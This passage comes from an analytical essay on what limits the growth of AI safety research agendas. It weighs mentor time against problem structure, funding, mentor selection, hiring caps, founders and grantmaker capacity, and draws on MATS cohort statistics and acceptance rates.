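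Jeremy confirmed that Kidd had the right two mentors in mind and admitted that he didn't know the details. He had already added a note calling his comment a low-effort criticism without argument, and he praised MATS as very well run. But he still thought MATS should defend its choice of problems on the merits, as its staff often did, rather than by deferring to a committee.

The case against MATS in particular is therefore weak, but the same thread contains better support for the general charge. Another MATS mentor thought a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow, and pointed out that fellows' careers benefit most from results others can easily see, even when their mentors want them to spend the time thinking. That mentor had begun choosing fellows who would be happy to spend their time thinking. Kidd also said MATS had moved from theoretical towards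 empirical mentors and agendas, and thought it was good that fellows now spent more time on experiments.

None of this shows how many people drift, or whether their new problems are worse. A critical reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought that much of what Wentworth calls avoidance is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. To settle this, the two sides would first have to agree on which problems matter. But if the charge of avoidance is right, an agenda could grow from 5 juniors to 50 without getting any closer to answering its central question.

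### How structure uses up mentor time

Juniors also need more of a mentor's time when a problem is vague, so the structure of the problem can itself cause a shortage of mentors. Each junior needs m = k(1 − s)c hours of mentoring a week, where k is the number of problems the junior meets, s is the share solved alone and c is the hours of help needed for each of the rest. On the detection task, a junior might meet 10 problems a week, solve nine alone and need half an hour's help with the other. On the definition task, a junior might meet only 4 problems, solve one alone and need two hours' help with each of the rest, or 6 hours in total. A mentor with 6 hours a week could guide 12 juniors on the first task and 1 on the second. These inputs are illustrative, not measured meeting hours.

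The second agenda has one mentor, who is fully booked with one junior. A shortage of mentors and the structure of the problem can both limit its growth. The agenda could take another junior if it had a second mentor, or if a clearer problem halved the hours each junior needs. But if there are only two separate pieces of work, a third mentor would not allow it to take any more juniors.

The effect grows over time. In the starting case of the earlier growth formula, each mentor had 4 juniors and the number of mentors grew by 10% a year. With 1 junior per mentor and everything else the same, the number of mentors shrinks by 5% a year. Slow feedback makes this worse by lengthening training. Knowledge that is hard to put into words, which Kidd counts among the things juniors get from an apprenticeship, also makes it worse, because juniors have to learn in person what the field hasn't written down.

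Mentoring doesn't necessarily help most where problems are vaguest. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), TsviBT, who worked on the hard problems of alignment for about a decade, tells newcomers that they can't get the understanding they need by reading and will have to work it out themselves. TsviBT recommends that mentors of very motivated people give firm but highly abstract advice, so that those people can find new ways of thinking. If this is right, a few hours of mentoring may help nearly as much as many, and the main limit is the time a person needs to think.

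TsviBT also expects the most important problems to attract less funding and mentorship because they are hard to explain and judge. Small theoretical agendas will therefore tend to have both vague problems and few mentors, while large experimental ones have clearer problems and more mentors. Comparing the two can't show whether the vagueness or the lack of mentors matters more. That would take a case where the number of mentors changed but the problem didn't, or where the problem became easier to divide but the mentors stayed the same.

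### What each view predicts

Three kinds of event come close to such a comparison. The table assumes that the agenda has enough money and qualified applicants throughout.

| Event | If mentor time is the limit | If problem structure is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A second good mentor joins | About twice as many juniors do useful work on the central question | Work on the central question hardly speeds up, and the new mentor may start a different line of research |
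| The only mentor leaves | Juniors stall, but recover when an equally good mentor takes over | Work already split into clear pieces continues, while work that depended on one person's understanding stops and is slow to restart |
| The agenda gains a standard benchmark | It grows only as far as each junior now needs less mentor time | Many more people contribute, including some without a mentor |

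The cleanest test of this view is whether an agenda grows faster after a second mentor arrives, as long as the question stays the same. New mentors often bring their own funding or a new idea, or arrive because the organisation had already decided to expand, as may have happened at MIRI. These factors could themselves speed growth, so a more useful case would be a mentor who joined for an unrelated reason, such as a family move. The two mentors may also see different routes to an answer, so it matters whether the second mentor's juniors work on the original question.

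The loss of an only mentor is harder to interpret, because an agenda still defining its problem would probably collapse on either view. The person who guided the juniors was also the one who understood the problem as a whole. The recovery is better evidence. If a capable replacement gets the same juniors working again within a few months, they mainly lacked guidance. If the replacement spends years rebuilding the ideas, the agenda depended on one person's understanding of the problem. The histories of particular agendas include some such cases.

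A benchmark, meaning a shared test with an agreed score, changes the structure of a research problem without adding mentors. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a similar change in a robot factory. Engineers have to find, build and test each round of improvements before they start the next, so extra staff can't remove the wait. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. A benchmark can likewise turn one long argument about whether a method works into many separate attempts to raise a score.

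Rapid growth after a benchmark appears could mean that either the structure of the problem or a shortage of mentors had been the limit, because a benchmark also lets juniors check their own results, which saves mentor time. Mentor hours can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose two mentors with 12 hours a week between them guide 8 juniors for 1.5 hours each, and the agenda grows to 24 juniors after the benchmark appears. If each junior now needs only half an hour, the mentors can guide all 24, and their time may have been the limit all along. If juniors with a mentor still need 1.5 hours, but 16 others do good work without one, the agenda had mainly lacked work that people could do separately. In both cases, someone has to check that a higher score still bears on the central question, since the benchmark may only have given people an easier problem.

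## The view that money, selection and jobs set the pace

An agenda with willing mentors and plenty of separate work can still fail to grow, because someone also has to pay for the juniors, accept the mentors into a programme, open permanent jobs and run the organisations that offer them. On this view, one of these steps usually fails before the supply of mentors runs out, and mentors seem scarce because many available mentors never get juniors to guide.

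### Money for places

A fellow in MATS's winter 2027 cohort costs $43,200 in stipend and computing alone, so a million dollars pays for at most 23 fellows, whoever mentors them. SPAR is remote and part-time and pays no stipends. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that these features made SPAR easier to expand and that its latest round had taken about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. These cheaper places may do less for an agenda, though. Kidd would bet that SPAR's participants have much less research impact on average than MATS's, but admits that the programmes differ in many other ways.

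The field as a whole doesn't seem very short of money for training. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and training and noted that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Something other than money is probably limiting those programmes.

However, money for the field doesn't always reach a particular agenda. Zurek thinks well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety probably comes from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Various constraints stop it from funding whole categories of projects, so an agenda in one of those categories may have good mentors but no money for juniors.

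Manifund, a smaller funder, gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to spend on early projects. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* lists opportunities that the largest funder might miss among Manifund's targets. At MATS's rates, even the largest of these budgets would pay for only nine fellows, which could start an agenda but not expand it to 50 people.

According to Kidd, funders have deliberately slowed the growth of some new organisations, and an influential memo in 2022 argued that a mass movement would dilute the field's quality. Kidd accepts that slowing an organisation can be right in particular cases, but thinks the habit discourages people from building anything ambitious.

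### Who counts as a good enough mentor

MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. A low acceptance rate could mean that an agenda is short of mentors, because too few people could guide juniors well, or that it is short of approved mentors, because programmes or funders turn capable people down. These shortages differ only if selection is imperfect or places are limited. According to Kidd, a hundred or more would-be mentors were good enough but still missed out, which suggests that the two do differ.

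Selection also affects which agendas have mentors later. If a programme's expert advisers rate an agenda highly, its mentors get fellows, who write papers on it. Some of those fellows later apply to become mentors, with the publications and references that selectors look for. Willing mentors on an agenda that the advisers rate poorly get no fellows, so the agenda gains few new mentors.

The earlier growth formula can include this if a is the share of willing mentors whom selectors approve, and only approved mentors train anyone:

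g = a·(h/m)·(q/T) − d

With the starting values used before (4 juniors per mentor, three years of training, 15% becoming mentors and 10% of mentors leaving each year), an agenda needs half its willing mentors approved to keep their number steady. Suppose two agendas each have 10 willing mentors, and a committee approves 80% of them on one agenda and 40% on the other. The first agenda grows by 6% a year and the second shrinks by 2%. After ten years they have about 18 and 8 willing mentors, of whom the committee approves about 14 and 3. Even with the committee's standards unchanged, the first agenda has gone from twice as many approved mentors as the second to more than four times as many.

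By then the committee could cite the favoured agenda's many papers and mentors as evidence that it chose well, but it would have much the same evidence if it had been wrong.

The calculation leaves out other routes, such as PIBBSS or a university, through which a mentor rejected by MATS can take juniors. Kidd also says that MATS deliberately accepts some mentors for diversity, puts people with differing views on its selection committee, and requires selectors to declare conflicts of interest. And the committee is supposed to turn down poor mentors, since their juniors would be less likely to become good mentors themselves.

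Selectors can also be too cautious about experience. When Kidd first approached Neel Nanda about mentoring for MATS, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as Kidd recalls, no significant experience of mentoring. Kidd now considers Nanda one of the most impactful mentors in AI safety. A committee that mainly counted papers would probably have said no. (This is one success, remembered by the person who made the bet.)

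### Limits on hiring

The headcount rules that Teichman reported for MATS Research kept some larger organisations from hiring juniors they could have supervised. In the formula for J, such a rule acts like a low F, because it limits the number of salaries even when the organisation could pay for more. Suppose five senior researchers each have 6 hours a week for juniors, and each junior needs 1.5 hours. They could guide 20 juniors, but if the organisation allows only 12 juniors, 12 hours of senior time go unused each week.

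Some of those hours may go to fellowships instead, since companies such as Anthropic provide mentors for MATS. That could help explain why fellowships attract so many would-be mentors while employers take on so few juniors.

Leading AI companies also fill many jobs with engineers they already employ, because putting a safety method into a product requires senior engineering skill and knowledge of the company's systems. A fellow from outside has little chance of getting one of these jobs, however good their mentor was.

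It's unclear how many juniors the headcount rules keep out. Teichman describes these rules as an exception and doesn't count the organisations affected. Kidd reports that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling each year, which doesn't fit a tight cap. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) estimated that about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on its scalable alignment team, and said that the company would love to hire more but few great researchers were working on the problem. That is weak evidence against a cap, because managers can sincerely want more great researchers without having posts to offer them.

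### Kidd's case for more founders

If existing organisations can't hire enough people, someone could start new ones. *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) argued for this but conceded that it is normally much smarter to join an existing organisation, get mentorship and help it grow from within.

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Kidd reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 120% a year (revised up from 50% in the original post) and applications from fellows by 80%, but that the number of people working in AI safety research was growing by only 25%. At that rate, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. Kidd considers how it could become 10 to 100 times larger in the same period, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year, and names training programmes and founders as the primary constraints.

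Kidd thinks the field discourages founders by giving researchers more status than founders, and often better pay and access to offices and advisers. He also thinks that people who worry about catastrophic risk tend to be too cautious to enjoy starting companies. He would like more incubators, and grants specifically for new organisations.

The gap between applications and jobs suggests that something after the application stage is slowing growth. But a lack of supervisors, salaries or suitable applicants would produce the same gap, so these figures can't show that the cause is a lack of founders. Kidd called the post "a lot of hot takes" and pointed out his conflict of interest as a founder.

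Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that anyone who only wanted a bigger field could work at Anthropic, DeepMind or FAR Labs, which can take in very many people. He thought the consequences would often be quite bad. Kidd didn't think a great founder would do more for the field's growth by joining one of them than by starting a research organisation or training programme. Habryka's claim about capacity is hard to reconcile with the headcount limits that Teichman found, although teams may differ. If Habryka is right, new organisations matter most for agendas that the largest employers don't pursue.

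Nanda objected that founders need experience in the field first. They must constantly judge what is best, usually with no mentor to defer to and often with no clear feedback when they are wrong. To Nanda, most attempts to found interpretability organisations seemed doomed, and it was a struggle to think of any AI safety organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. If that is right, founders come from the same small group as senior mentors, and the shortage of founders is largely a shortage of senior people.

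A commenter asked whether Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, was a counterexample. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, describes its origins in Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). He began AI safety research on the side in 2022, paused a machine-learning PhD, and joined MATS in early 2023, where he developed an agenda and found Apollo's first staff. So he needed a senior researcher's time, but not many years in the field. Hobbhahn says that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, and that his mentor there supported the plan.

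Another commenter doubted that more founders would change which agendas grow. Customers eventually stop paying for a bad commercial product, but AI safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and local prestige. A large one also needs money from Open Philanthropy, whose outlook the commenter considered close to Anthropic's. Ambitious founders would therefore tend to build what that funder and the companies already like. The commenter had more hope for "reluctant founders", researchers who start a team because they see work they can't do alone.

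Kidd liked this comment and expected the bias to shrink as the field became larger and more diverse. That may depend on who funds the growth, since ten new organisations that rely on the same funder could easily end up with similar agendas.

Zurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. Every relevant post relied on anecdotes or reasoning from vague information, and Zurek knew of no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising founders. Zurek had been around the field for only four months and drew heavily on Kidd and MATS, so Zurek's review is more useful as a guide to what people have published than as an independent check.

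### The case for generalists

A new organisation also needs people to run it. In April 2026, Topaz and colleagues argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%. They think the field has more good ideas ready to use than people who can organise the work and get governments and companies to adopt those ideas. Their generalists include programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff and founders.

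They base this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They report that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract no more than five qualified applicants, despite hundreds of applications. They also expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and seven programmes for other kinds of work to train about 300.

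The imbalance in the fellowships' training figures may roughly match the mix of existing jobs, since the same authors estimate that a few thousand people do research in AI safety and a few hundred do other work. The hiring figures are better evidence, though they come from unnamed organisations and the authors' own experience. Nobody measured what an extra researcher achieves, so the claim about smaller returns is a judgement. The authors also had a programme to promote, a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists run by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field.

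Their explanation is plausible, though. Zurek notes that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. On a small agenda, a head of operations could also free up mentor time. A founder who hands over 6 hours a week of contracts and recruitment can mentor four more juniors, if each needs 1.5 hours a week. The apparent shortage of mentoring time before the hire would have been caused by the lack of an administrator.

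Employers may be making generalists scarcer than they need to be. Topaz and colleagues say that programme managers and similar staff need real commitment to the mission and a good understanding of the field. But several participants in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most generalist jobs, whereas the judgement and outside contacts that senior roles require take years to build. One commenter, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised to hear of a shortage because many experienced people in the bootcamp want to move into such work.

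### Too few people to give the money away

Grantmakers have to assess a grant before an agenda can spend it. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and often leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, where Bergal works, gave away over $150 million in 2025 with 11 staff, or nearly $14 million each. F is therefore the money that grantmakers have time to award to an agenda, which can be much less than donors are willing to give.

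The shortage of grantmakers' time probably hurts small agendas most. Checking a $100,000 proposal from an unknown researcher can take as long as renewing a $5 million grant to a familiar programme, so a busy grantmaker can give out far more money by renewing. More donations could make the shortage worse. Zurek expected a stock-market listing by Anthropic to bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* calls for dozens of new grantmakers.

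Bergal thinks that many of the marginal hires at organisations such as Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams would have more impact founding or helping to lead organisations that bring people into the field. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of those hires could do such work, but that those who could should strongly consider it. In a 2023 survey of 329 people by Bergal's team, 60% named something the team had funded among the four main influences on their careers. But the survey is about how people enter the field, so it can't show that an agenda with hundreds of applicants needs more of them.

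A grantmaker told Zurek that when an effective senior person moves into grantmaking, the loss of their other work may outweigh the benefit of having them award grants. An agenda with two mentors could be hurt more by losing the one junior likely to become its third than helped by a faster grant decision.

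## Whether fellowship programmes run short of mentors

Fellowships are a good place to look for a mentor shortage because they can count both their mentors and their juniors. The table gives both counts for five MATS cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
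| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The summer 2025 numbers come from *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025). The summer 2026 numbers in the table are what MATS planned. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which analyses applications to that cohort, reports about 120 offers.

Over three years, the number of MATS mentors grew almost sevenfold, but the number of fellows only doubled, reaching 120 in summer 2026. If mentors had been the only limit and each had still taken four fellows, that cohort would have had 400. Either each mentor now takes on less work, or something else limited the cohort.

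### Why each mentor has fewer fellows

Many more people now offer to mentor. In summer 2023, MATS put out a broad call for mentors and turned away only about two of the people who responded. Applications to mentor then rose from 87 for winter 2024-25 to 115 for summer 2025 and 275 for summer 2026. With so many volunteers, MATS can take on a large number of mentors and assign each of them one or two fellows.

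Mentors also seem to ask for fewer fellows than they used to. In winter 2023-24 they had about three each, and MATS reports that most had asked for more. A year later, mentors who applied asked for an average of 2.6. This may be because new mentors start with fewer fellows. Of the 23 mentors that MATS names for winter 2023-24, 16 were new to the programme, and one mentor in that cohort said the experience had given them the confidence to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two. But smaller requests can't explain the whole drop in fellows per mentor, because the mentors MATS accepted for winter 2024-25 had only 2.0 each.

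Some of the fall may come from how MATS counts mentors. Its summary of winter 2023-24 gives 20 mentors, but the list has 23 names, which would make the ratio 2.7 instead of 3.2. In summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects in a single shared stream, and some projects had more than one mentor. Kidd's figures suggest that many mentors didn't come through the open round. MATS turned away about 80% of the 275 applicants, leaving about 55, but planned for 100 mentors. The others may have been returning mentors who didn't have to apply, or colleagues who joined a shared stream.

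Counting each team of co-mentors as one mentor would raise the ratio for summer 2026. But to bring it back to 4, the 100 mentors would have to form 30 teams, averaging more than three people each. That seems unlikely, since many of the programme's streams have one or two mentors.

The average also hides how unevenly MATS distributes fellows. In winter 2024-25 there were 2.0 fellows per mentor, but the median fellow shared a mentor with two others. These figures are compatible because large groups contain more of the fellows. If one mentor has ten fellows and nine mentors have one each, the average is 1.9, yet more than half the fellows are in the group of ten. In summer 2024, the median fellow had shared a mentor with only one other, so from a fellow's point of view the groups had become larger. (MATS treats co-mentors as one mentor in these figures.)

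Mentors also continue working after the main programme, and extensions have become longer. In winter 2023-24, 63 fellows worked for 10 weeks, and MATS accepted 36 of them for an extension of about 16 weeks. That makes roughly 1,200 weeks of work by fellows, or 60 for each of the 20 mentors. In summer 2026, the 120 fellows had about 12 weeks each. If three quarters of them stay for another nine months, the midpoint of the 6 to 12 months that MATS offers, the total is about 4,950 weeks, or 50 per mentor.

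On this measure, work per mentor fell by about a sixth, while the number of fellows per mentor fell by more than 60%. The estimate assumes that fellows keep the same mentor throughout and counts every week equally, though MATS says mentors support fellows less often during the extension. Still, much of the apparent fall in mentors' workloads may come from counting fellows only when they arrive.

MATS's move to three fellowships a year, which brought its first autumn cohort in 2026, further complicates the comparison. A mentor who takes one fellow in each cohort now takes three a year, and with nine-month extensions could be guiding most of them at once.

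### How MATS filled 80 places in winter 2024-25

The winter 2024-25 selection round is the best evidence on whether MATS runs short of mentors, because MATS published both how many fellows the would-be mentors wanted and how many they got. The 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for 223 fellows. MATS expected to take 80, or 36% of that number.

To choose among the mentor applicants, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12. The 12 came from nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and most of them rated only applicants whose research they knew well. Advisers could score each applicant from 1 to 10 and recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows for that person. The median applicant had four reviews.

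MATS generally accepted everyone with an average score of 7 or more, and some people between 5 and 7 whose work would make the cohort more varied. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from their former fellows and research managers to decide how many fellows to offer. MATS set the cut-offs partly to reach a total of about 80 fellows, so a score of 6.5 didn't mean someone would be a bad mentor. With money and space for 120 fellows, MATS might well have accepted more people with that score.

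Some of the rejected applicants must have been unsuitable, which raises the question of whether MATS would have had enough good mentors for a larger cohort. It accepted 38, or 44% of those who applied. If they had asked for the average number of fellows, their requests came to about 97. So even if every rejected applicant had been unfit to mentor, the accepted mentors would have wanted about 17 more fellows than MATS had places for. (They may have asked for fewer than average, but a shortage of mentors would require an average of less than 2.1.)

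Some accepted mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS offered the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list, and finished with 77 fellows, three short of its target. MATS says it added fewer mentors and fellows at that stage than it had hoped.

The number of places therefore limited the pool as a whole, while some individual mentors reached a limit of their own. A mentor who asks for four fellows, is offered two and takes both would take more if MATS had more places, but a mentor who is offered three and takes two would not. The second mentor is probably short of time, although a lack of suitable applicants would produce the same result. In summer 2023, one mentor took no fellows because none of the applications met their standards.

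The three empty places are weak evidence of a shortage. They made up less than 4% of the cohort, and a place that opens up late in the process is hard to fill because the new mentor still has to choose a fellow.

### Fellows per mentor by research track

A programme could have enough mentors overall but too few on one agenda. MATS sorted its winter 2024-25 applicants and mentors into five tracks, and the table adds the ratio of applicants to mentors in each.

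| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |

(The applicants add up to 86, one fewer than MATS's total.)

Interpretability had the most fellows per mentor, but the number of interpretability mentors in this cohort reflects MATS's preferences more than the supply of volunteers. Interpretability also had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. MATS had announced after the previous winter that it wanted less interpretability in its programme and more work on evaluations, oversight and control.

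One unusually large group can also raise a track's ratio of fellows to mentors. In winter 2023-24, Neel Nanda had 10 of the 63 MATS fellows, and the other 19 mentors averaged 2.8. In a comment on MATS's account of that cohort, Nanda pointed out that mentors take such different numbers of fellows that counting fellows is a better way than counting mentors to see where the programme's resources go. By summer 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows and was keen to take more. On an agenda with a mentor like that, the number of mentors is a very poor guide to how many juniors it can train.

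Governance had half as many fellows per mentor as interpretability, even though MATS turned away nine people who offered to mentor in governance. Governance mentors may have wanted only one fellow each, or MATS may have given them few places. The same is true of agency, which covers cooperative AI, value learning and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are.

MATS turned away at least six would-be mentors in every track, so no track lacked volunteers. But a track is much broader than an agenda, so individual agendas could still have been short of mentors. The 15 people who applied to mentor in the agency track, for example, may have included many who worked on cooperation between AI systems and hardly any who could guide a fellow in agent foundations. Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, compared with six on control. MATS tried to correct for this imbalance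 by paying special attention to specialists' ratings when it chose mentors for neglected areas.

### What MATS meant when it called mentor time its limit

A year earlier, by contrast, MATS said in its account of winter 2023-24 that "our limiting constraint is mentor time" and gave this as a reason for setting difficult application tasks. It would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one who would waste a mentor's time.

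But according to the same account, MATS was short of both mentor time and money for fellows, and couldn't admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. Its leaders allocated places by asking where one more fellow would do the most good. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. Most mentors got fewer fellows than the maximum they had asked for, some got their maximum, and two got more.

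The clearest sign that money was the limit is that MATS could take more fellows after lowering the stipend. MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the grants, cut it from $40 to $30 an hour after former fellows said that many of them would have come for less. MATS estimates that the savings paid for about 18 more fellows, so the old rate would have covered only about 45 of the 63. If mentor time had been the limit, MATS could not have used the savings to add those 18.

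A lack of money can also contribute to a shortage of mentors' time. MATS paid an outside company to test applicants' programming, but it could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should be tested. With more money, MATS could have tested everyone first and saved mentors much of that reading, and it planned to do this for the next cohort.

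MATS also asked the mentors what they would have given up to take one more fellow. Of these mentors, 95% said time on their own projects and 20% said time with their other fellows, so at least 15% gave both answers.

Only a fifth of mentors said that another fellow would take time from their existing ones. If mentors set aside a fixed number of hours for juniors, nearly all would have said so. Most could have made time by doing less of their own research, so the hours each mentor gives, h in the formula for J, are partly a choice. A mentor who thinks their own research matters more than mentoring will stop at two fellows, while one who thinks mentoring matters more might take eight.

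Mentor time wasn't the limit, but it was expensive, which helps explain why it could seem to be. In the same survey, 74% of mentors said that mentoring took time from projects they were also pursuing outside MATS. The mentors who gained working hours from having a research manager valued each hour at $690 on average, judging by the size of grant they would have accepted instead. At that rate, two hours a week with a fellow for 10 weeks is worth $13,800, more than the fellow's $12,000 stipend. The $690 is a rough figure from a small survey, but it shows why MATS would be careful with mentors' time even when they were willing to give more of it.

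Taking on a fellow helps an agenda grow only if the fellow's work makes up for the mentor's lost research. Far fewer mentors than expected said that MATS had advanced their own agenda, which MATS attributed to first-time mentors hoping for more than was possible in 10 weeks. But one mentor credited an earlier cohort with a whole line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding to its internal activity. Another, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, found a researcher and then got them hired to work on her agenda. So an extra fellow can slow an agenda slightly for a few months and still enlarge it afterwards.

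Money may now limit MATS less than it did before. Between autumn 2026 and winter 2027, MATS raised the stipend from $5,000 to $6,400 a month and doubled the maximum computing budget on technical tracks to $16,000 a month. A programme that badly needed money for places would be more likely to spend less on each fellow, as MATS did in 2023. But MATS may need to offer more to attract the people it wants, so the increases don't prove that it could afford a much larger cohort.

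### Other programmes that need the same mentors

Anthropic planned the pilot of its Fellows Program for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time for six months with mentors from the company. Fifteen fellows for six months need about as much mentoring as 33 fellows for 12 weeks, if they meet their mentors equally often. In late 2025, a new fellow reported being one of 32 chosen from more than 2,000 applicants, an acceptance rate of less than 2%.

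SPAR's 300 or so places are a poor guide to how much mentoring it provides, because its participants work only part-time.

Constellation, which also has an office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. Zurek, who wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, had a mentor and worked full-time for six months in Astra's track for people who want to build up the field. Zurek considers Astra quite similar to MATS, but notes that an applicant who suits one may not suit the other.

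These programmes share some mentors. Anthropic's researchers mentor both MATS fellows and the company's own fellows. When MATS asked its winter 2023-24 mentors what they would have done if they hadn't mentored for MATS, some said they would have mentored for a different programme, and Astra was running at the same time. Adding up every programme's mentors would therefore count some people two or three times.

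The 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to complete research fellowships in 2026 would need roughly 1,700 to 2,100 mentors at MATS's ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor. Only a few thousand people do research in the field. Most programmes must therefore give each mentor more fellows, use fairly junior mentors, or use the same mentors several times a year. Each of these approaches allows the number of fellows to grow quickly without more senior mentors.

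The expected number of fellows is also hard to reconcile with the field's growth rate. If 3,000 people do AI safety research and their number grows by 25% a year, as Kidd estimated, the field gains 750 researchers a year. If 80% of 2,000 new fellows stayed in the field, as MATS's pre-2025 alumni did, it would gain 1,600. Either the field is growing faster than Kidd thought, or many people complete more than one fellowship, or other programmes place a far smaller share of their fellows than MATS does. Zurek suspects that short and remote programmes do place fewer. In any case, fellowships already seem to train more people than the field takes on, so adding mentors to them would not necessarily speed up its growth.

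### Why a low acceptance rate doesn't show what is scarce

People often treat low acceptance rates as evidence that fellowships lack mentors. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) notes that programmes have far more applicants than they can accept, and Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 15% in winter 2023-24 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, *MATS fellow selection* reports 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%.

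MATS's acceptance rate fell because applications grew fivefold between winter 2023-24 and summer 2026, while the number of fellows almost doubled. The number of mentors also grew fivefold over that period, so the lower acceptance rate does not show that mentors became scarcer.

A low rate can have several causes even at a single moment. This table shows three invented programmes, each with 2,000 applicants.

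| | Suitable applicants | Mentors can guide | Money pays for | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 400 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 5% |
| Programme B | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| Programme C | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 5% |

A fellowship programme might accept only one applicant in 20 because it has too few mentors, too little money or too few strong applicants, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether it is short of mentors.

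Acceptance rates also depend on how many programmes each person applies to. If 5,000 people each apply to four of ten programmes, and each programme has 100 places, the average programme gets 2,000 applications and accepts 5%. But if nobody takes two places, 1,000 people, or 20% of applicants, get into a programme. Making it easier to apply would lower the published rates further without changing how many people get in. The first form for MATS's autumn 2026 programme took only one or two hours.

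For summer 2026, MATS made 120 offers and put about 63 more people on its waiting list. If they were all good enough, the cohort could have been about 50% larger without running out of suitable applicants. MATS had also turned away a great many would-be mentors, so something other than the number of applicants or willing mentors was probably limiting the programme, such as money, staff, housing or the standard it sets for mentors. The move to three cohorts a year is consistent with a limit on offices, housing or staff, because each new cohort can reuse them.

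The supply of suitable applicants may be larger than the waiting list suggests, though, because some of the people MATS rejected would probably have done as well as some it accepted. *MATS fellow selection* compared several cohorts' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows, and concluded that the applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Scores on a standard programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them.

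Zurek's finding that many fellowships leave places unfilled suggests that they are not short of mentors. A programme with empty places has money for more fellows and, if it has already recruited its mentors, enough mentor time for them. Zurek thinks governance fellowships may have empty places because they struggle to find applicants who meet the basic requirements. The finding comes from Zurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time. Zurek doesn't say how many places were empty, which matters because 20 out of 80 would suggest a serious lack of suitable applicants, but three would mean little.

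A fellowship programme can have unfilled places and still be short of mentor time, because busy mentors may turn down applicants who need more help. In winter 2023-24, individual MATS mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants.

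## How many juniors one senior researcher can train well

For summer 2026, MATS planned for 1.2 fellows per mentor, but a few mentors take eight at a time. When an agenda has one or two senior people, it matters a great deal whether each of those eight fellows learns as much as they would in a group of one or two.

### The hours mentors offer

Mentors tell applicants in advance how often they expect to meet. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, puts his fellows in pairs and sees each pair for an hour and a half a week. In MATS's summer 2026 programme, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, offered each fellow an hour alone and everyone a two-hour group meeting. Mentors at the Alignment Research Center meet each fellow for at least an hour and often for two or three. The table shows what each arrangement would take with eight fellows. (I.e. for comparison only: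 the Center divides its fellows among several mentors.)

| Arrangement | Mentor hours a week for 8 fellows | Meeting hours each fellow gets | Fellows that 6 mentor hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda: 1.5 hours per pair | 6 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Demski: 1 hour each, plus 2 hours together | 10 | 3 | 4 |
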